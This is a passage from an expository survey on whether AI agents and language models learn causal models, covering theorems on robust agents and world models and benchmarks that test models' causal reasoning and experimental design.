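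The theorem does not imply that training will produce such an agent. When a classifier learns from pairs of features and labels, the pairs show that the two are associated but not which one affects the other. Richens and Everitt point out that no training method can then guarantee good performance under shifts in both without further data or assumptions. Unlabelled examples from changed conditions could help, because a change in the labels will alter the features only if labels affect features.

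The theorem partly supports Pearl, who argued that coping with changed conditions requires a causal model. It also weakens the usual charge against deep learning, because it applies to any agent regardless of design or training. A critic who accepts that a system copes with all these changes must also accept that it has some information about causes.

### Where the theorem stops

The basic theorem covers only tasks in which the decision does not change the part of the environment that determines the score. Labelling an X-ray is such a task because the label doesn't alter the patient's condition, but driving a car or running a factory is not. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proving that agents which adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model even when their actions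 affect the environment.

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. They argue that this does not weaken their conclusion, because adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one. An agent that copes without being told could ignore the information and cope just as well. The assumption matters more when an agent fails. In the guessing example, an agent with a perfect causal model will still guess wrongly if it has no way of knowing that q has risen to 0.5. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) develops a planning method for agents that are not told which shift has occurred, in which the agent keeps running estimates of both the shift and the state of the world.

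No existing system has shown low regret under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, and nobody could run all the tests needed to confirm it. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would still imply some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. The theorem does not apply to a system that fails the condition altogether.

Robust performance also guarantees a causal model only of what influences the score. The harbour software, for example, had the objective of minimising low barometer readings. To do this reliably under changing conditions, it would need to model how air pressure and its own adjustments move the needle, but not storms, which have no influence on the needle. Robust performance on a proxy is therefore evidence that a system understands the proxy, but the system may have little information about what the proxy was meant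 to measure.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They define a world model as an estimate of those probabilities. The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals that it must achieve in order, such as reaching a room and then pressing a button. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

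They proved that the agent's choices determine each transition probability P to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof again uses the point at which a choice flips. Suppose a lever works with probability 0.8 each time it is pulled. To meet its goal, the agent must commit with its first move to one of two outcomes: the lever works at most k times in the next 100 pulls, or it works more than k times. A good agent bets on "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k reaches 80, so the switching point reveals the lever's probability of working.

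Transition probabilities can be estimated accurately even from an agent that often fails, if its goals are long enough. For an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the formula gives a transition probability of 0.8 to within 0.08 at a depth of 101, and to within 0.008 at a depth of 10,001. Rare events are harder to recover. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, even a perfect agent at depth 101 gives an estimate only to within about 0.014, which is more than the probability itself. An agent can thus pursue fairly long goals successfully without having learned how likely a rare accident is.

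Richens and colleagues also showed that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals, where success depends only on the next state. An agent can be optimal at all such goals while its choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. If it chooses one lever over another, this shows at most that the first is more likely to work, whether their chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01. A world model becomes necessary only when the agent has to achieve several things in sequence.

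One experiment used agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging for applying such results to imperfect systems, although the environment was tiny compared with those that commercial agents encounter.

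The 2025 theorem bears on a long dispute in robotics over whether intelligent behaviour needs internal representations. In the early 1990s, Rodney Brooks argued that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot handle a wide range of multi-step goals without learning a model of its environment, whether or not its designers built one in. They add that the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the environment's full state.

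A world model in this sense contains less causal information than the model in the 2024 theorem. Suppose each state of the environment includes both a pressure and a needle reading, and the agent has no action that touches the needle. The same transition probabilities may fit whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. The agent can achieve all its goals without knowing which is true, until someone else bends the needle. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. Success at many kinds of tasks in familiar surroundings is weaker evidence of causal knowledge than success after the surroundings have changed.

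### Weaker assumptions and smaller models

*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an online summary of the 2024 paper, places that paper in a wider programme of "selection theorems", which are proofs that any agent selected by some criterion, such as good performance, must have some property, such as a world model. Work in 2026 has made the criteria more realistic and shown that some of them imply little.

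The 2025 theorem applied to deterministic agents, which always make the same choice in the same situation. Many trained systems choose partly at random, and in computing, randomness can sometimes replace a deeper understanding of a problem. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that an agent that chooses partly at random must still learn its environment if its failure rate is below one half. The model recovered from such an agent is less accurate than one from a deterministic agent, but the error still shrinks towards zero as goals get longer. Cifuentes also extended the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and showed that a much smaller family of goals is enough.

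Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the worst-case condition with an average one, so an agent can do badly on some tasks as long as it does well overall. The proof treats each task as a bet on whether an event will happen. If the event has a 90% chance and the agent bets against it with probability w, it loses a fraction 0.89 × w of the best possible success rate. An agent that loses 5% on such bets therefore chooses the wrong side less than 6% of the time. If the event had a 55% chance, an agent with the same loss would choose the wrong side more than a quarter of the time, so performance on bets with nearly even odds reveals little.

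Nayebi also considered an agent that sees only part of its environment. Even if the agent bets perfectly at even odds, its bets show only whether each event is more or less likely than not. Two environments can have different probabilities but the same best bet in every case. To find the probabilities, a tester must offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance until the agent switches.

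If we can treat the agent's actions as interventions, the recovered model gives the effects of those actions, which is the second level of Pearl's ladder. Nayebi proved that the model does not, in general, give counterfactuals. Two versions of the coin model predicted the same results for every experiment but differed on what would have happened in a particular case, and an agent could perform perfectly in either without knowing which was true. Good performance on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a system can judge, for example, whether a particular patient would have recovered without treatment. An agent needs to learn only the distinctions that its tasks test.

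In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) relax the assumption that an agent must succeed at many goals. They accept the 2025 proof as valid but find the kind of goals it uses unnatural, so they study an agent that maximises a single reward, which is closer to how engineers usually train such systems. They ask how much someone who knew nothing about the environment would find out about it by learning which policy is optimal. For an environment with n states and m actions, the answer is exactly n log m bits for any reward that is higher in some states than in others.

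The proof relies on symmetry. With m actions and n states, an agent that always takes the same action in the same state has mⁿ possible policies. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of all possible environments, so learning which one is optimal reduces the number of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

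With 20 states and 5 actions, this information comes to only about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment requires 1,900 probabilities. A system that maximises one number in one setting can therefore be optimal with only a small part of a world model. The result covers only optimal agents that have no memory and do not randomise, and Harwood and colleagues leave other agents to future work.

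The formula holds even for an agent that cares only about the next step, provided it might start in any state. This is compatible with the finding that agents with immediate goals need no world model, because the two results measure different things. Knowing which action is best in each state rules out most environments, and that counts as information. But it puts no limit on any single transition probability, so it would not let anyone predict what an action will do.

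### Robustness and brittleness as evidence

These theorems imply that if a trained system kept its regret low across a wide range of interventions, it would have to contain a causal model of whatever affects its score. The claim that deep learning cannot grasp causes would then be false for that system. High scores under training conditions do not show that a system has such a model, because it can achieve them using correlations that happen to hold under those conditions, or using the 46 bits that suffice for a single reward.

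Failures can help locate gaps in a system's causal model. Suppose the storm-forecasting software moves to the mountains, somebody tells it the altitude, and it still predicts a storm every morning. Its policy evidently lacks the link between altitude and air pressure, although it may have learned other links. If nobody had told it the altitude, the same failure would be much weaker evidence of that gap. A system can also have the right model but make a mistake in planning. Giving it the correct causal model and repeating the test can help separate the two explanations. If it then decides well, it probably lacked causal knowledge. If it still fails, the problem is at least partly in how it uses the model.

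## Tests that ask language models causal questions

Applying the theorems about robust agents would require far more testing than anyone could carry out. Asking a language model questions is much easier, and researchers have published many sets of causal questions since 2023. A typical question describes a situation and asks something about it. The designers start from a causal model, which determines the answers at all three levels of the ladder, so they can work out the correct answer in advance and compare the language model's answer with it.

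For example, a designer could take the harbour's model and replace low pressure, the low needle and the storm with the made-up words wug, dax and fep. The designer would state that wug makes both dax and fep more likely, and that dax has no effect on fep. The designer would add that wug is present on 20% of days, that dax happens on 95% of days with wug and 5% of days without it, and that fep happens on 70% of days with wug and 5% of days without it.

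| Rung | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Is fep more common on days with dax than on days without it? | Yes, 59% against 6% |
| Intervention | If someone made dax happen every day, would fep become more common? | No, it would stay at 18% |
| Counterfactual | Dax and fep both happened yesterday. Would fep still have happened if someone had prevented dax? | Yes, because dax has no effect on fep |

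A program can produce thousands of causal questions. The best-known set made this way is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and others released in 2023. Its program picks a causal diagram, a type of question and a set of probabilities, puts them into words using templates, and computes the answer, which is always yes or no. More than 20 later studies have used CLadder's questions, according to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026).

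Test designers have several ways to stop a model from answering from memory. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses nonsense names such as Ziklo. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaces the meaningful words in existing questions with placeholders such as X1. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses questions built from news published after the models' training data ended. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) generates every distinct causal diagram with two to six variables and labels the variables with letters. None of these methods prevents a model from learning regularities in how a test's questions are written, which proved to be very important.

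### Why the early results conflicted

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and others tested GPT models on questions that included which of two named quantities causes the other. A model can answer such a question from what it has read about, say, altitude and temperature. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), reports that the models also beat earlier methods on questions about what would have happened otherwise. Zhao and colleagues add that those questions were simple. They typically gave one premise and asked what would have happened without it, so success on them is weak evidence that a model can handle situations with many interacting events.

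Jin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result by removing everything a model could recall. They told models which variables correlate and which are independent, said there were no hidden variables, and asked whether a causal statement follows. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Then "A directly causes C" follows, because the only causal diagram that fits has arrows from A and B into C. Now suppose all three correlate, but A and C are independent once we know B. The arrows could run from A through B to C, from C through B to A, or from B to both A and C, so "A directly causes B" does not follow.

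All 17 models tested, which ranged from BERT-based classifiers to members of the GPT-3 family, did little better than chance. Plain accuracy is a poor measure on this test because fewer than one in five of the 207,972 statements are valid, so a model could be right 81% of the time by rejecting them all. Further training on the questions raised the scores, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers changed the variable names or reworded the questions.

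In the first results from the CLadder benchmark, GPT-4 answered 62% of the questions correctly and LLaMA-1 answered 44%, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark's developers concluded that language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causes.

Chi and colleagues tested LLaMA 2 7B, LLaMA 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose training data ended between September 2021 and August 2023, on causal questions drawn from news articles published from January 2024 onwards. All four did much worse than on older question sets. On the hard version of the new test, Claude 3 Opus answered under 70% of questions correctly and LLaMA 2 about half. Chi and colleagues concluded that the models mainly retrieve causal knowledge and cannot derive it. But besides covering newer events, the hard version contained deliberately misleading causal claims, which would lower scores even on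 familiar subjects.

They also argued that predicting the next word makes a model depend on word order, which often differs from the order in which causes and effects happen. This argument is weak because a network that uses all the preceding text can learn that "because" introduces a cause after its effect.

Both results can be right, because the studies mostly measured different abilities. A model can do well on questions about familiar pairs by reciting text it was trained on, so the parrot argument predicts success on them. Working out which diagrams fit a list of correlations takes a long deduction that few people could do in their heads, and the models of 2023 usually had to answer without writing out many intermediate steps.

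### Three questions about one passage

If each rung's questions come with different texts, a low score on one rung may only mean that its texts were harder. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the same texts for every rung, with one question per rung about each of 4,145 passages, mostly from news and Wikipedia. In its example, a man has a clot blocking an artery to his heart. The questions are what caused the shortage of blood to the heart muscle, what to expect if doctors reopen the artery, and whether there would have been less damage if they had found the blockage at the first screening.

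At the lowest level here, the passage states or implies the cause, often with a word such as "causing", and the model has to choose it from five options. This is not association in Pearl's sense. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples; guessing would score 20%.

| | Finding the cause in the text | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
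| People | 96 | 93 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94 | 82 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 93 | 82 | 72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87 | 72 | 61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87 | 53 | 43 |

The two Qwen models, with 32 billion and 4 billion parameters, are equally good at finding a cause in the text, but the larger one is far better at the other tasks. Worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77%, still well below the human score.

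Li and colleagues designed each wrong option to represent a particular mistake. Each one contradicts the passage, adds information the passage does not support, reverses cause and effect, or states a true but irrelevant fact. When Gemini 3 Flash failed to find a cause, it chose an irrelevant fact 46% of the time. On counterfactual questions, 51% of its errors were unsupported statements and 26% were contradictions. It reversed cause and effect, the mistake in Pearl's example of the rooster and the sunrise, in 14% of its errors at the lowest level and 7% of its errors on counterfactual questions.

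Many of these errors may come from choosing answers the text doesn't support rather than from misunderstanding causes. An answer that reopening the artery would halve the patient's risk of death counts as wrong if the passage gives no such figure, but choosing it still shows an understanding of what the procedure does. In a small follow-up, marking the relevant sentences in the prompt raised scores by 2.5 to 4.6 points.

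The filter against memorised answers may also exaggerate the gap with people. Before writing the questions, Li and colleagues showed GPT-5 and two other models pairs of events without the passage, and kept only the pairs that all three judged causally unrelated. GPT-5's background knowledge was therefore unhelpful or misleading for every pair in the test. Li and colleagues did not filter the pairs by what the human participants believed.

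### When the words change

Yu and Zhou tested whether models rely on a question's causal structure or on its familiar words. They replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X1 and X2 but kept the diagram and probabilities the same. A model that computes its answers from the structure should score the same on both versions.

The main tests covered 14 models, from Phi-3-mini to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. On CLadder's intervention questions, the average score of the nine largest fell from 64% to 58%. For the five smaller models, the change depended strongly on the subject. Scores fell by 21 points for stories about vaccines and 12 for smoking, but rose on some less familiar subjects. This is good evidence that what these models had learned about vaccines and smoking affected answers that should have come from the stated figures.

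The nine largest models' scores fell much more on two other question sets, from 92% to 62% on one and from 81% to 63% on the other. These questions rely on everyday knowledge and do not state a causal model, so when Yu and Zhou replaced every noun, they removed information that anyone would need. For example, a person who reads that an X1 fell off an X2 cannot tell whether it broke. The larger drops are therefore weak evidence about whether the models can reason causally.

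Some of the renamed CLadder questions also seem faulty. In one printed example, the figures give the chance of X3 (freckles), but the question asks about the chance of X2, which stands for something else, so the original answer no longer follows. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that renaming sometimes produces awkward grammar, but argue that this cannot explain why the drop is concentrated in certain subjects and question types. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the overall pattern, but a weaker one of the drop's exact size.

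The main experiments also required models to answer immediately, without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 3 points on CLadder, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Clarke and colleagues let a stronger model, GPT-5.5, reason before answering. It scored 95% on CLadder questions with ordinary words, 94% on those with nonsense words and 95% on those whose causal links contradict common sense. Its answers on this test evidently did not depend on familiar vocabulary.

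### Faults in the tests themselves

Clarke and colleagues doubt that a score of 95% shows any causal reasoning. They examined the program that generates CLadder's questions and found that it puts clues to the answers in them. Many questions about the effect of an action include two percentages, such as a 42% chance of the alarm ringing for people who do not drink coffee and 66% for those who do. The model must then say whether drinking coffee will increase the chance. It can nearly always get the right answer by comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". Questions of this type should lead anyone who ignores a confounder to the wrong answer, as the barometer example would, but these hardly ever do.

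The clue is even more obvious in questions about collider bias, the misleading correlation that appears between two independent causes when we look only at cases where their common effect occurred. The answer is always "no" when the question asks whether one cause affects the other, and always "yes" when it asks whether one cause does not affect the other.

Clarke and colleagues measured how much such clues help by training a random forest, a simple method that combines many small decision trees. They gave it only superficial features, such as the length of the question, the first few probabilities and the presence of words like "increase" and "not". It answered 87% of newly generated questions correctly. They also trained four publicly available language models on CLadder questions. All four started between 52% and 64% accuracy, then passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.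 CLadder's questions have been public since 2023, so commercial models may well have trained on them too, but nobody outside the companies can check.

Clarke and colleagues then removed information from the questions. Removing the description of the causal diagram and the background conditions lowered five leading models' scores by at most 4.2 points. Even when some or all of the probabilities were missing, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers argue that a model performing formal causal reasoning would have dropped to chance, but a competent reasoner forced to answer yes or no would also use whatever clues remained. The experiment shows that a model can do well on CLadder without formal causal reasoning, so a high score is poor evidence of it, but it doesn't show how the models answered when they had all the information.

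Two of the study's own results are hard to explain by shortcuts alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, immediate answer | GPT-5.5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an action | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| Collider bias | 100 | 57 | 94 |
| Counterfactuals with definite outcomes | 49 | 70 | 94 |
| All ten types | 87 | 81 | 95 |

GPT-5.5 did little better than guessing on CLadder's collider questions when it answered immediately, and did well only when it could reason first. This suggests that it had not absorbed CLadder's clues in training, because we would expect it to know the easiest one, which answers every collider question. On counterfactuals with definite outcomes, the superficial features did not help the random forest, yet GPT-5.5 with reasoning was right 94% of the time. It may have learned subtler clues, but a simpler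 explanation is that it worked out at least some of the answers.

Immediate answers can be erratic. Clarke and colleagues ran individual questions 100 times on GPT-5.2, removing one small piece of text at a time. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to about zero. On a nearly identical question about other things, the model was right only 8% of the time even before any text was removed. A conclusion based on either question alone would have been badly wrong.

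Finally, the study argues that success on CLadder does not carry over to CounterBench, the counterfactual test with nonsense names. In one CounterBench question, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog leads through several steps to Wrox. Without Nuv there would be no Druk, so Plog and eventually Wrox would happen. Every commercial model tested scored close to 50%, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, which scored 52%.

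These scores may reflect the prompt more than the models' ability. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers. Chen and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-4o, a much older model, and it scored 53% with an ordinary prompt. Its score rose to 89% when they gave it worked examples and told it to list the causal links, infer what had actually happened, make the hypothetical change, trace the consequences and check the result. Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference averaged 98% on 200 of the questions, which took them four hours. GPT-4o could evidently apply the rules once it was given a procedure, so a score near chance does not prove that a model lacks the ability. CounterBench also seems to contain clues to the answers, since the random forest trained only on CLadder scored 79% on it.

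### Training on simulated causal problems

If models reason poorly about causes because they have seen too few worked problems, developers could generate more. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had GPT-5 write small computer programs, each a complete causal model. GPT-5 added one variable at a time, up to ten, and gave the variables meaningless four-letter names. Running a program with one variable fixed gives the correct answer to an intervention question. For a counterfactual, the system finds background conditions that fit what happened, then reruns the program with the hypothetical change.

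The researchers used these problems to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024. The model attempted each problem, and they trained it further only on its correct solutions, moving gradually from systems of two variables to systems of eight. They then tested it on new problems with nonsense names and on problems with medical terms, which it had never seen in training. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right value for every variable in the system.

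Training raised the small model's score from 15% to 39% on the nonsense problems, which were like those it was trained on, and from 18% to 31% on the medical ones. GPT-5.5 scored 45% on the nonsense problems and 61% on the medical ones. The gap between the two models therefore shrank from 30 points to 6 on the nonsense problems, but only from 43 to 30 on the medical ones. A newer small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 40% on the medical problems without this training.

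Some of the results suggest that the model learned more than GPT-5's habits in writing programs, although the trouble with CLadder gives reason to suspect otherwise. The model also improved on problems that other researchers had built, including some based on school mathematics. Training on programs helped with the same kinds of problems in ordinary language as well. In another experiment, a larger Qwen model improved about as much from simulators it had written itself as from GPT-5's. Correct feedback seems to have mattered more than having a stronger model write the simulators, at least for systems of this size.

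GPT-5.5's 95% on CLadder looks less impressive beside its 45% on the nonsense problems. It was given every rule of the system and still made at least one mistake in most of those problems. CLadder is much more forgiving because it asks for a single yes or no. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in a sample of errors on CounterBench. In 86% of them, the model had identified the causal links correctly but made a mistake working out the consequences.

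A perfect score on these simulated problems would show that a language model can apply a causal model that someone else has written down, but not that it has a causal model of anything outside the question. The question supplies all the rules, and an ordinary computer can follow them without error, which is how the researchers obtained the correct answers. Applying a given causal model is useful to an engineer who has a reliable diagram of a machine. In medicine or economics, people mostly argue about which arrows belong in the diagram, and these problems do not test whether a language model can work that out. The task of inferring causes from correlations comes closer to testing this, although it also guarantees that no cause is hidden.

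### Models and people on the same problems

Psychologists have long studied people's causal assumptions with a task that leaves part of the causal model unstated. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on the same 11 judgements that 48 New York University students had made in an earlier experiment. Each problem describes two independent causes of one effect but does not say how common or how strong the causes are, so no single number is correct. Some patterns of answers still make more sense than others.

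One of these patterns is explaining away. If the lawn is wet and we learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. Dettki and colleagues describe such judgements with a formula in which each cause that is present gets its own chance of producing the effect:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Suppose rain and the sprinkler each occur half the time, both have a strength of 0.8, and b is 0.1. On a day when the lawn is wet, the chance of rain is 89% if the sprinkler was off and 54% if it was on.

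That is a difference of 35 points, whereas the students' judgements differed by only about 10. The students also tended to treat one cause as evidence for the other before knowing anything about the effect, although the instructions said the causes were independent. Most of the language models avoided both errors, explaining away more strongly than the students and treating the causes as independent. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) had made the same comparison with four models. In the larger study, only a minority of models tended to link the causes as the students did, so learning from human text does not necessarily pass on human errors.

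The students' weak explaining away may be partly justified. If both strengths and b are 0.4, the formula gives a difference of only 6 points, because a wet lawn then often has some other cause. The students did give more weight to unmentioned causes than most of the models did. It is harder to use unmentioned causes to justify believing that independent causes are linked.

Irrelevant sentences in the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, and asking the models to reason step by step largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern of answers stayed almost the same when random strings replaced the variables' real names and when distracting text was added. Dettki and colleagues had no human results for these altered versions, so we do not know whether the students' answers would have been as stable.

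Other errors depend on the model family. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT models often identify a causal link between two events in a text when there is none. This may be because writers use words like "therefore" to mark causes but rarely state that two events are unrelated. Qwen models often make the opposite mistake and classify a text as having too little information when it has enough.

The models' strict reading of the lawn problem is right if the question lists every cause, but in practice questions often leave some out. A mechanic who hears that a flat battery or a loose cable could stop a car from starting, and finds the battery flat, will usually still check the fuel. A model that treats the two named causes as the only ones may stop looking too soon.

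## Tests in which AI agents run their own experiments

A model answering a written question has only the facts in the question. In 2026 several research groups published tests in which an AI agent has to gather the evidence itself. The designers build a hidden causal model and let the agent make a limited number of observations or interventions. The agent then gives a final answer, and a program compares it with the hidden model. The variables usually have random names or random roles, so that the agent can't recite an answer from memory.

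### One episode, step by step

In an invented episode modelled on these tests, the agent must find which of three variables, called kov, ruz and mip, directly cause an outcome, Y. In the hidden model, each unit of kov adds 2 to ruz and 1 to mip, and each unit of ruz adds 1.5 to Y. The agent starts with observations, which use less of its budget than experiments, and finds that all three variables rise and fall with Y. It then runs four experiments. In each one, it sets a variable to −1 in one group and +1 in another, and compares the average Y of the two groups.

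| What the agent sets | What happens to the other variables | Difference in Y | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| mip | Left alone | 0 | mip is only a correlate of Y |
| kov | Left alone | 6 | kov affects Y, directly or through something else |
| kov | Held at 0 | 0 | kov has no direct effect on Y |
| ruz | Held at 0 | 3 | ruz affects Y directly, by 1.5 per unit |

An ancestor of Y is a variable that affects Y, perhaps only through other variables. Here kov is an ancestor but not a direct cause. The second experiment can't distinguish the two, because ruz changed along with kov and carried the effect to Y. Holding ruz fixed blocks that path. An agent that stopped after the second experiment and reported kov as a direct cause would be wrong, even though it had intervened on kov and measured the result correctly.

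The distinction matters when somebody changes the system. If an engineer fits a regulator that keeps ruz constant, adjusting kov will no longer change Y. An uncontrolled experiment can also miss a direct cause. If kov lowered Y directly by 3 per unit, this would cancel its effect through ruz, and the second experiment would show no difference.

Because nothing in this episode is hidden, the agent could also get the answer from its observations. kov and Y are unrelated among records with the same value of ruz. Regression, a standard statistical method, makes this kind of comparison across all the records at once.

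### Good analysis, poor experiments

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran 6,727 episodes of this kind with 13 models. In 3,802 of them, every effect was linear, as in the example. In the other 2,925, effects on the outcome could be nonlinear.

To test data analysis separately from experimental design, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model, ready-made data on 15 systems. The model found exactly the right direct causes in 14 of them when the experiments had held the other variables fixed, and in 9 when they had not. The difference is only five systems, but it is in the direction we would expect from the example. In a separate study, the researchers showed the model the causal diagram and asked only how large the effects were. It still ran no controlled experiments in any of 15 attempts.

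They also traced each wrong answer to the first step at which the agent's evidence fell short. Experimental design accounted for 94.4% of the traced errors in the straight-line episodes and 84.5% in the episodes with curves. In these cases, the agent had never tested the variable, had tested it without holding the others fixed, or had used too few samples.

The 94.4% figure largely reflects one model. Sonnet 4.6 made 2,876 of the errors, while the three other models with at least twenty errors each made 215 in total. The method also ignores what an agent could have learned from its ordinary observations. When Liu and colleagues ran the missing regressions on records the agents had already collected, the share of errors due to missing evidence fell from 94% to 31%. In most cases, the agent had data that contained the answer but did not extract it, which is as much a failure of analysis as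 of experimental design.

Larger budgets helped, mainly because agents tested more variables. With 125 times the budget, agents identified exactly the right set of causes in 78% of straight-line episodes, up from 17%. Even then, they ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes, and at smaller budgets they ran none. They could succeed without one because an uncontrolled experiment gives the right answer unless one cause acts through another. Uncontrolled comparisons accounted for 44% of errors in systems where this happens and 1% in other systems.

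Small changes to the task improved the agents' technique. Limiting how many samples an agent could collect at once raised the share of exact answers from 21% to 64%, and the share of episodes with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%. When given a written five-step procedure, three models that had never run controlled experiments averaged between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode. Their shares of exact answers reached 87%, 73% and 40%.

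GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, ran controlled experiments without being told to and scored 100% in the same comparison. In the episodes with curves, eight models each ran a median of 5 to 12 controlled experiments without prompting. Failing to hold other variables fixed is therefore common among weaker models but not true of language models in general.

Scoring only the final answers would have hidden much of the weakness in how the agents experimented. The two weakest models in one comparison gathered conclusive evidence on only 2% and 5% of the possible causes, yet named exactly the right set of causes in 13% and 33% of episodes.

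*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that an agent can predict well with an inaccurate causal model. Agents studied one crystal and then had to predict the resonance frequency of another that followed the same hidden rules. With six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from records alone, but its causal diagrams scored only 0.47, where 1 means every arrow is right and none is missing. When it could also intervene, its diagram score rose to 0.80 and its prediction accuracy fell to 80%.

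We should expect part of this gap, because the agent could see all the second crystal's other properties and so needed only the rule for the frequency, not the arrows among the other properties. The theorems about good performance also imply that success at a task is evidence only of the knowledge the task requires. Poor checking also contributed to the gap. Failed runs left about half of the permitted interventions unused and ended with hypotheses that contradicted the agent's own data. Adding one explicit check against the data raised the share of correct predictions from 48% to 60% in systems of four variables.

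### Repairing a failing system

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder and more realistic task. Something has gone wrong in a production system, which now yields less than before. The agent must work out why and propose a repair, using no more than 15 experiments. Each simulated system, or "world", has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals.

In one world, a greenhouse waters its plants about 12 times a day when the best setting is nearly 26. Through several hidden steps, this damages the leaves and reduces the yield. Some treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with the yield, but only because all three depend on the planting date. Correcting the watering raises the yield of a typical unit by about half. The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at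 random, so knowledge of real greenhouses does not help.

A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least 90% of the improvement from the best repair the researchers' own search had found. For full acceptance, the agent also had to identify the misleading correlates and a signal that marks the hidden cause, and to say whether each relevant control helps or harms. GPT-6 Astra met both conditions in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%.

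Many models did far better when the researchers posed the causal question for them. In a second part of ACED, the agent still had to request data, but it was given yes-or-no questions to answer, such as whether one named variable affects another. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 98% correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had repaired almost nothing, answered at least 96% correctly. The GPT-6 models were the best at repairs but scored between 62% and 94% on these questions, depending on how the researchers organised the agent's work. Being good at answering causal questions evidently does not guarantee being good at finding the right ones to ask, or the reverse.

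The simulator recorded every experiment, so Chen and colleagues could see where each attempt at a repair stopped. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls separately and in the helpful direction in nearly 90% of worlds, compared with 44% for Claude Opus 5.5. Only about half of the GPT-6 models' attempts reached a working repair, and the others most often lacked a second control or the right dose. Across all agents, those that tried a working repair recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of working repairs came with a correct explanation.

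Some of these failures may come from poor record-keeping. Agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When given the full history, GPT-6 Astra raised its acceptance rate from 41% in its first run to 56%. GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve. Its score varied between 22% and 43% over three identical runs, so small differences between models mean little here.

### The surrogate trap and the problem of two causes

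The worlds in ACED have nine kinds of hidden structure, each of which defeats a different way of choosing a repair from correlations. For six of the nine kinds, the table gives the percentage of worlds in which the recommended repair worked.

| Hidden structure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control moves the reading but not the true objective | 72 | 78 | 72 |
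| Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| The records suggest moving a control the wrong way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2 | 6 | 0 |
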